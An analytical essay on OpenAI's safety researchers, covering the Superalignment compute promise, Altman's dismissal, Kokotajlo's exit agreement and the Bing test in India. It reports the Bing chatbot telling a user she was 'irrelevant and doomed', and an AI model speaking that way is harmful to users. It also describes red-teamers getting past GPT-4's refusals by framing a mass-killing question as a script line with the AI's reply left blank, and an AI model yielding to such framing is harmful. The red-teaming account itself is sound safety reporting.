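Sutskever testified about the dispute in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland. Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted. At the board's request, he prepared a document on Altman's dishonesty that he said was 52 pages long. He confirmed that Altman's conduct included "undermining and pitting executives against one another", and said such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely.

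Natasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, gave similar reasons in a video deposition. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she cited lies, resistance to oversight, and concerns raised by OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. McCauley and Sutskever both connected this to safety, since a board that gets false information from its chief executive can't supervise anything he builds. Neither is reported to have mentioned the Superalignment team's compute.

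Altman's loyalists may not have been the only people who denied the safety team compute. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had talked about Altman's behaviour "for a long time" before they discussed removing him. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said in her own deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Yet Kahn's sources name her as one of the people who refused the team's requests for compute.

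The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that Brockman then resigned, Microsoft moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit. The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the merger.

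Within days he signed the petition for Altman's return. He called this a "Hail Mary" and said that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". He said he had stayed off the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. This is hard to reconcile with careful planning, and Sutskever himself has acknowledged that the process seemed rushed.

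Ilya Sutskever's testimony deserves some caution because he now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, and still holds OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion. Running a competitor might give him a reason to damage Altman, but he would lose a great deal on his shares if he succeeded.

Sutskever, as a board member, had voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. That vote was the strongest formal power any safety-minded employee of OpenAI has held. Altman returned a few days later, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. Some press reports said he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving.

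Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute got worse after the crisis. Another disagreed and said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

The disagreement bears on how much Sutskever's standing had helped the team get compute. If the five are right, having a powerful sponsor did bring the team chips, which it lost once he was gone. If the shortage was just as bad in the autumn of 2023, even a co-founder with a seat on the board could not get OpenAI to start keeping a promise he had written himself. Both accounts could be partly true if there was a shortage in the summer that became severe in the winter. Kahn's article has no figures for the months before and after November, so it cannot show how much Sutskever's absence affected the team's supply. Growing demand for ChatGPT could also have reduced that supply during the same months.

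The five-to-one split among sources is also less decisive than it looks. People who lived through the crisis would remember it as the turning point, and colleagues on a team of 25 would have talked about it and settled on a shared explanation. The dissenter's version is worse for OpenAI, because it takes away the company's excuse that the team's leader had just tried to remove the chief executive.

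### Leike's last months and his resignation

Leike now led the team alone. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan for a chip venture that would need $5 trillion to $7 trillion in investment. Many employees learned of it from the newspaper. "Everyone was, like, 'Wait, what?'" Leike told Farrow and Marantz. When Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", Leike sent him a message urging him not to falsely suggest that the effort had approval.

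This small incident shows another way a company can use a safety team. Altman was telling employees that the safety teams knew about his plan, which would reassure anyone worried by it. Leike objected to this use of his team's name, but nothing in the published account suggests that he could affect the plan itself.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. In a series of posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that they had finally "reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He said that OpenAI had in recent years let its safety culture and processes take "a backseat to shiny products", and that it was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI.

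Leike's remarks about compute were milder than the headlines about them. He wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting "harder and harder to get this crucial research done". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, which agrees with the five sources who dated the worst of the shortage to the period after the board crisis. The accusation that OpenAI broke the 20 percent promise came from Kahn's anonymous sources, not from Leike. His own comment on the promise came two years later, when he said it had kept people at the company.

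Leike's main complaint was about OpenAI's priorities. More compute would have helped his team, but it would not have changed how OpenAI decided what to launch, so he may well have left even with the full 20 percent. But disputes over priorities in an AI company are largely about who gets compute, and his team's compute was the only priority for which OpenAI had committed to a specific figure.

Altman and Brockman replied jointly that they were grateful to Leike for everything he had done, and that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work" as the stakes rose with each new model. They described an approach built on rigorous testing, world-class security and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful future models to testing the models OpenAI was then developing.

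A reasonable argument for that approach is that researchers can test their ideas on existing models, whereas nobody has a superintelligent system on which to test a method for controlling one. Leike and Sutskever had answered this in their 2023 announcement, writing that researchers could study many of the problems empirically on existing models. But neither man was still there to make that case. Nothing Kahn quotes from the reply addresses the team's compute or the promise.

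Unlike Leike, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research.

OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers, from several teams, who had left in the preceding months. Leike also went to Anthropic. His complaints are about OpenAI and cannot show whether he has had more say over compute or launches at Anthropic.

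### What the team produced

The best-known result of the team's ten months is a December 2023 paper on what the team called weak-to-strong generalization. The paper addresses the problem in the team's founding plan, that people will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. No such system existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a weak AI model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and a strong one for the superhuman system.

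The researchers had a model of about GPT-2's level answer a set of questions, then trained GPT-4 on those answers, mistakes included, as if they were correct. GPT-4 could have learned to copy the mistakes, but it did considerably better than the weaker model. On language tasks, with some changes to the training method, it performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, still well short of GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

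In the experiment, a weak model supplied the labels for training a stronger one, which ended up with only part of its full ability. Kahn's description of this as successfully getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one is too generous. The result is encouraging because it suggests that imperfect human supervision might draw out more knowledge from a model than the supervisors have, but it doesn't show that a person could keep a superhuman system from doing harm.

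According to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. No one can know what those ideas would have produced. The paper shows that the team could do original work with the share it had, and that working inside OpenAI was valuable, because outside researchers could not have trained GPT-4 in this way. But no published account identifies a launch or product decision that OpenAI made differently because of the team's findings.

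### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In the summer of 2024, five US senators sent Altman a list of questions about safety at OpenAI. They first asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

This wording differed from the 2023 promise in two ways. The senators asked about OpenAI's computing resources in general, not just those it had secured by July 2023, so the commitment would have grown as OpenAI added more and become much more expensive. They also asked about AI safety in general rather than superintelligence alignment, which would have made the commitment much easier to meet.

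Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. His letter accepted the senators' broader description of what the 20 percent was for, but still calculated it from the original, smaller base, the resources that OpenAI "had secured". He also wrote that the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. On 1 August, Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

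If OpenAI always meant the 20 percent to cover safety work across the company, the Superalignment team's 1 to 2 percent is weak evidence of a broken promise, because other teams could have been using the rest. For example, if the promise was 20 percent of 10,000 chips, the Superalignment team could have had 150 chips while the company used 2,000 for safety in total.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the new team was their "chief basic research bet" but that they expected "many teams to contribute". Strictly speaking, they dedicated the compute to a problem rather than a team, so it is a simplification to say that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its compute.

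But in 2023 the problem was "superintelligence alignment", which OpenAI carefully distinguished from its other safety work. In the announcement, OpenAI said that the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. Chips that OpenAI used to stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers would count towards the 20 percent under the 2024 wording, but not under the 2023 wording.

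The difference could be very large, because a lot of ordinary product development can also be counted as safety work. Training a chatbot on human ratings makes it less likely to help with a crime, but also more pleasant to use. OpenAI could justify counting all, half or none of the compute used for that training as safety compute. Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute any team had received, or what the company counted as a safety effort.

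The later account is also hard to reconcile with what people inside OpenAI reportedly said at the time. If the 20 percent was always meant for safety work across the company, Leike had misunderstood a promise he wrote himself, and Murati could have corrected him when he complained to her. According to the New Yorker, she told him that the commitment was unrealistic. A company-wide commitment would have been far more realistic than the one Leike thought he had, because OpenAI could have met it by adding up the safety work of all its teams.

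As of October 2026, about nine months of the four years remain. On the most lenient reading, which allows most of the compute to come in the fourth year and counts all safety work, OpenAI may still keep its promise, or may already have kept it. A researcher deciding in 2023 whether to stay at the company is unlikely to have understood the promise that way.

### Evidence from the 2026 trial

The trial of Musk's lawsuit gave lawyers a chance to question people under oath about the promise. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and several people who knew about the team's compute testified, including Sutskever, Murati and Brockman. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to WTOP News' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The press accounts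 of Sutskever's testimony don't mention the share of compute his team received.

In cross-examination, a lawyer asked Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, whether she understood that developing AI required massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. The question suggests a familiar defence of OpenAI's commercial turn, that the company has to make money because its mission requires chips. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed the computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

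Her answer is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint that a crucial part of the mission was going badly for lack of chips. But the two had different jobs: Campbell's team considered the risks of AGI, such as a few companies gaining too much power, which is work that depends more on people and time than on processors, while Leike's plan required training and testing large models. His team's shortage is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's defence, because if that defence is correct, the commercial deals brought in the chips and the team still didn't have enough.

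Campbell also gave a different date for the end of the Superalignment team. The Mendocino Voice reports her saying that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her own team and disband Superalignment. Kahn had reported the disbanding in May 2024, within days of the event, based on people who knew the team. His date is more likely to be right. Campbell was recalling events from well over a year earlier, and she or the reporter may have confused two reorganizations.

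The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It did not have to decide whether OpenAI kept its promise to Leike's team, so the verdict has no bearing on that question. OpenAI has not published its quarterly compute budgets for 2023 and 2024, which would settle most of the argument over the team's share.

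## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's governance team

Daniel Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD to work at two research groups, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, before joining OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. OpenAI asked him to forecast AI progress. Unlike Leike, he didn't lead a team or have a published promise to cite. A forecaster can tell executives what he expects to happen, but they decide whether to act on it.

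Kokotajlo told Vox in May 2024 that he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. It is hard to say when that hope proved wrong, because OpenAI could always answer that the time for more caution had not come yet.

Kokotajlo also remembers a more definite expectation, which he calls "the plan that we had as of 2022" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Under that plan, OpenAI and the rest of the industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers could then use the results as a template for regulation.

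The companies made commitments of that kind in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But in August 2024 OpenAI came out against SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. He and William Saunders, a research engineer who had also left, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith". The Decoder quotes them as saying they joined OpenAI to ensure the safety of its systems and resigned because they "lost trust" in the company.

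"Betrayal" may be too strong. A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, and Kokotajlo does not say who at OpenAI had agreed to the plan.

### How he lost confidence

Kokotajlo's account mixes events with his opinion of the company, which depends heavily on his forecasts. In his previous job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he saw a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. Someone who believes those numbers will find almost any AI company reckless, even one that follows all its own rules. A reader who expects AGI in 2050 could accept all of Kokotajlo's facts and still disagree that OpenAI is "recklessly racing" to build it first.

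Kokotajlo says that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by putting more of OpenAI's effort into protecting against AI's dangers and less into improving its models. He says that Altman claimed to agree and that nothing much changed.

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July of that year and published the Preparedness Framework in December. The Times gives no month for the conversation, so it may have come before or after either. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that the team never got most of its compute and that publishing a framework is not a pivot. Still, "nothing much changed" is a judgment, and OpenAI could point to things it did that year.

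Kokotajlo was already thinking of leaving when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman's return, and the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety, "sort of sealed the deal". He told Goldman that since then it had felt as if Altman and Brockman were "consolidating power", though he admitted he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote in an email to his team, adding that he was worried the company was rushing forward regardless and rationalizing its actions. On his online forum profile, he still says, as he did then, that he left because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

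### Microsoft's test in India

Kokotajlo's most specific complaint is about a safety review that he says Microsoft skipped. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment, such as its use in a product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft says the process began in 2021 and that models including GPT-4 went through it.

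In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot on users in India. Semafor reported in February 2023 that the chatbot had told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative answering questions there didn't seem to know what was happening.

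Fortune (2023) reported that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, had found a complaint on Microsoft's website that apparently dated from November 2022. He thought Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia. If the date is right, Microsoft had a written warning about three months before it launched the chatbot in the United States, where it became notorious as Sydney. These complaints are good evidence that something was wrong with the chatbot, because the users wrote them before anyone was arguing in public about a safety review. The users could not have known which model they were talking to or whether anyone had reviewed it.

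Kokotajlo made those two claims second-hand in June 2024. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the safety board then learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

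Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, Madhyamam reports. So Kokotajlo's information about the model was right and the company's denial was wrong. Shaw's other point, about the approval in early 2023, may still be correct, but a review then would have come after Indian users had started talking to the model.

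OpenAI's directors, who were separate from the joint safety board, learned about the test by chance. As director Tasha McCauley left a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes. The Wall Street Journal had published a similar account a year earlier, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. In that account, an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a meeting that Altman had attended.

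Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored". His on-the-record account supports Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board did nothing. But the two men later signed the same open letter about AI companies, and they may have heard about the test from the same colleagues.

It is less clear how much of this was OpenAI's fault. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, but according to Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised against it and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, the complaint against Altman is mainly that he did not tell his directors.

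Even that complaint holds only if the chief executive knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not disclose it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff. But it would be odd if an employee knew enough to call the test a breach and the chief executive had heard nothing.

The directors had other reasons to doubt what Altman told them about the safety board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, he said in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In the later dispute over whether lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review, OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed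 to him.

Thezvi lists the India test among the facts that he thinks justified dismissing Altman. McCauley later voted for the dismissal, so the employee who spoke to her may have had some influence on that decision. Nobody has reported that this employee was Kokotajlo, or that he objected to the test when it happened.

Thezvi also argues that the test plausibly had permanent effects, because text about Sydney's behaviour entered the training data for later models. The chatbot as a whole may have had such effects, but the American launch produced far more publicity than the Indian test. A review in 2022 would therefore have made much difference only if it had also changed or stopped the launch.

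Kokotajlo claims more broadly that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. The India test is one strong example, but showing whether it was typical would require the safety board's record on the other models it reviewed, including any it delayed without telling the public.

### Publishing about risk, and the count of departures

Kokotajlo told Goldman there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also described an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what was appropriate to publish. This would be a serious loss for a governance researcher, since writing was his main means of influence.

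He gave Goldman no example of a paper that OpenAI had blocked or altered, which makes the claim hard to check. But a chilling effect would produce few examples, because researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper.

The Superalignment team published its work on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, four months before Kokotajlo left, so OpenAI was not suppressing all research on superhuman AI. But that was a technical paper about a training method. A paper arguing that AGI might be three years away and that OpenAI was unprepared would have been much more awkward for colleagues lobbying lawmakers.

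Kokotajlo also explained why he thinks arguments like his fail inside a company. He said that what counts as a reasonable view there depends on what most people think and on their incentives, so it is unsurprising that AI companies conclude that their winning the race would be good for humanity. This is plausible, but it applies to safety researchers too, because people who have built careers on the danger of AGI also have colleagues who agree with them and incentives to keep believing it.

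Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August 2024. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said of the departures. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

Goldman names eight people who had left: Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo himself makes 12, so 14 is believable. The base of 30 is less certain because it depends on whom Kokotajlo counted as working on AGI safety. His figures also do not show whether OpenAI hired anyone to replace the people who left.

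The count doesn't show why people left, and Kokotajlo acknowledged he could not speak for all of them. Schulman, for example, did not accuse OpenAI's leaders of neglecting alignment research. The 16 who stayed may not have been powerless. Kokotajlo said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects, and OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models.

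An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial, but did not address the number. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, had given the New York Times the same statement in June in response to different accusations.

Goldman cites the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought that the AI safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity. On their view, the departures of AGI safety staff might do OpenAI little harm. But Goldman notes that some of the best methods for controlling existing chatbots, for example to stop them from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons, came from researchers working on AGI safety.

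### The exit agreement

Kokotajlo could say all this in public because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox in May 2024, and the blogger Willison reproduces her main passage. With the details that she added on social media, it worked like this:

1. A new employee received part of their pay as profit participation units, a kind of equity that for many people was worth more than their salary. They could sell the units only at events that OpenAI hosted.
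2. The joining paperwork said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units. The phrase ordinarily means a waiver of legal claims, and no one Piper spoke to had given the line much thought.
3. On leaving, the employee received a much longer contract. It included a non-disparagement clause that forbade them to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their life, and confidentiality terms that forbade them even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.
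4. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also shut former employees out of the events where they could sell.

The last power threatened even people who kept their units, because they needed the company's cooperation to cash them in. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

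Kokotajlo explained his refusal in a forum thread started by simeon_c, who suggested raising money for him. He wrote that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to a reader that this total included the equity.

Kokotajlo later valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. If that was 85 percent of his family's wealth, they had about $2 million in total and would have kept about $300,000 without the equity. TIME valued the equity at about $2 million, which would leave them somewhat more.

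"Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," Kokotajlo wrote, adding that he was not sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. His refusal left him free to call OpenAI reckless, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still barred him from disclosing confidential details that might prove it.

OpenAI changed its position almost as soon as Vox published the story. The company told Piper that it would not cancel people's equity for refusing to sign. When she asked whether this was a new policy, a spokesperson said the statement "reflects reality". Several former employees told her this would be a big change.

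The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement, in which he said he was embarrassed by the provision and "did not know this was happening". Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could keep people quiet, because an employee with most of their savings at stake would be unlikely to test it.

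Within days Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on whether Altman had been unaware of the equity terms. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that made former employees' equity conditional. According to Business Insider, one of these documents, dated 10 April 2023, was an incorporation document for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, as chief executives sometimes do, but that would have been careless, because the documents set the terms on which his employees held most of their wealth.

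By early June OpenAI had said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had signed. Releasing them went further than the promise not to take away their equity, because it also gave them permission to speak.

### What he changed before and after leaving

Kokotajlo does not regret joining OpenAI, though he wishes he had left sooner. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things and "probably made a positive difference", but he did not name a decision he had changed. His forecasts may have persuaded colleagues. The one specific request he describes, his appeal to Altman to pivot, failed by his own account.

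The dispute over exit terms is by far the strongest evidence of his influence. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019, and it backed down within days of the publicity. Anyone who had signed risked losing their equity if they told a reporter that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo had not signed, and he talked to Piper about it.

If, as Altman wrote, a team had already been fixing the exit paperwork "over the past month or so", OpenAI might have dropped the terms even without the scandal. But that work would have begun around mid-April, when Kokotajlo was leaving, so his refusal could have prompted it. A quiet change to the paperwork for future leavers also would not necessarily have released the people who had already signed.

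Kokotajlo deserves a large share of the credit, along with Piper and whoever leaked the documents to her. The Vox story also came out the week Leike resigned, when reporters and OpenAI staff were already watching how the company treated its safety researchers.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June. Kokotajlo helped organize the group of nine current and former OpenAI employees behind it, and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed. The letter asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously, and to support "a culture of open criticism". Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the group for free, explained that whistleblower laws typically protect people who report illegal activity; much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

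A similar letter might have appeared without Kokotajlo, since Saunders, Hilton and others had their own complaints. The actual letter cannot have caused OpenAI to drop the non-disparagement clause, because the company had already announced that change. It also did not lead OpenAI to set up an anonymous hotline, which Held said the company already had. The signers objected to such channels because confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

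Confidentiality also limited the letter's force. The title of Platformer's newsletter about the group, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, is a fair question, because people who could not disclose internal details had to ask readers to trust their general impression of the company. Still, people who had worked at the labs put their names to a public case for legal protection, and Kokotajlo deserves credit for helping to organize that.

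Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote in defence of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a few weeks later, in September 2024.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and become better than people at "everything" around the end of 2027. The New York Times covered it that month. By November Kokotajlo had moved his median estimate for AGI into the 2030s, according to the page *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

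He and his co-authors can take credit for the scenario and the attention it received, but a large readership is not in itself actual influence. OpenAI's communications staff would probably not have approved it if he had written it there. His resignation probably also helped him find readers, since TIME had profiled him in 2024 largely because he refused to sign.

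## Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig as advisers and evaluators at OpenAI

Unlike Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage had a formal role advising OpenAI's leaders. When he left in October 2024, after more than six years at the company, he was senior adviser for AGI readiness, responsible for telling the executives and the board how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for more capable AI. From December 2020 to November 2024, Steven Adler wrote rules for the use of OpenAI's models and tested what the models could do. Zoë Hitzig worked for two years on how the company built and priced its models, and resigned in February 2026.

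A company can refuse advice from people in these roles, ignore it, or accept it and change its mind later. Each outcome indicates a different degree of influence.

### Brundage's advice and his reasons for leaving

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage calls his advisory post at OpenAI essentially his dream job. In December 2015 he stayed up all night writing down what the company's founding might mean. He joined the Policy team as a research scientist and became head of policy research before taking the advisory post.

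Brundage says his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and led the work on its first several system cards. These claims are more concrete than anything Kokotajlo says he changed at OpenAI. The company kept using both practices, though it might eventually have adopted them without Brundage.

Brundage thanks Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, among others, for comments on earlier versions of the post. They could have objected if he had claimed too much, but he might also have been harsher if his chief executive had not seen the post.

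Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, described the red teaming of GPT-4 to Adler in a May 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse anything in its forbidden categories. The model refused when someone asked how to kill the most people possible, but it answered when testers wrote the same question as a line in a script and left the AI's line blank. Labenz had so little guidance that he wondered whether OpenAI was taking the work seriously. He felt better when ChatGPT launched with a weaker model and much firmer refusals.

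Adler, who had led the GPT-4 deployment through its early approvals, agreed that the first refusals were "very brittle". So the testers had found a real weakness. A later product was better, as one would expect if OpenAI used their findings, but Labenz doesn't know whether it did.

Brundage gives several reasons for leaving and says he can't rank them. One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not write about everything he thought important. He considers some limits reasonable at a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

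Brundage's account supports Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing better than Kokotajlo's own does, because Brundage left on good terms and knew the rules because he had drafted them. But like Kokotajlo, he doesn't name a blocked paper, and he doesn't accuse the company of suppressing research on risk. Fortune (2024) compared his experience with that of Helen Toner, whom Altman had berated for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. The comparison is loose, since Toner was a board member and had already published her paper.

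Brundage also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. He thinks AI is improving very quickly and lawmakers need to hurry, but he noticed that people dismiss this as hype when it comes from someone in the industry. He would lose some inside information by leaving, but he thought the public evidence was enough to make the case.

Brundage wrote that working at OpenAI was one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, particularly in safety and security, but that policy research was more often better done outside. His parting message urged colleagues to raise concerns inside the company, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. He did not advise others to follow him out, and his advice was much narrower than Amodei's, which was to stop arguing with someone else's vision.

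Brundage's remaining reason for leaving was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He doesn't say what they did about it, so it is unclear whether he was satisfied or tired of repeating himself.

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. If he is right about the leaders, getting them to spend money or delay products to close the gaps would have been harder than persuading them that gaps existed. He doesn't list the gaps, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI closed any.

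When Brundage left, OpenAI offered his next organization funding, free API access to its models, and early access to new ones. It assured him that it would not review his work before publication. Brundage appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. OpenAI had offered Kokotajlo much harsher terms six months earlier.

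### The AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

The AGI Readiness team grew out of OpenAI's governance group. According to Adler, the group had gotten policymakers interested in tests for dangerous capabilities and in controls on compute, and then looked for longer-term questions. Under Brundage, it decided to ask what the world would need to have in place if OpenAI or anyone else built AGI.

OpenAI broke up the team when Brundage left. Its economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage was transferring some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment.

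Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated Brundage's exit as a sign that OpenAI "as we knew it, is dead". Brundage did not complain about the team's breakup in his own post. But Rosie Campbell, who had led the dangerous-capability tests with Adler, cited his departure and the end of the team in her farewell message to colleagues, and wrote that she couldn't see a place for her to continue that kind of work. Former members could still study their own parts of the problem elsewhere in the company, but the team responsible for considering the whole problem no longer existed.

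Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, about a month before Brundage left. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

OpenAI replied that the team had been a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale* reported that OpenAI called the change a normal reorganization at a fast-moving company and said the work would continue across the organization. The article noted that OpenAI had not said exactly where the staff went.

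Press reports differed on what the disbanded team had done. As first circulated, Ropek's (2026) TechCrunch article *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* described a team that worked on making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The opening that Ftrain quotes from the same article describes a team that communicated the company's mission to the public and to staff. The second description matches OpenAI's, and it would be a mistake to equate this closure with that of the Superalignment team. But the team had taken over some of Brundage's projects, so part of the readiness work lost the team responsible for it twice in about 16 months.

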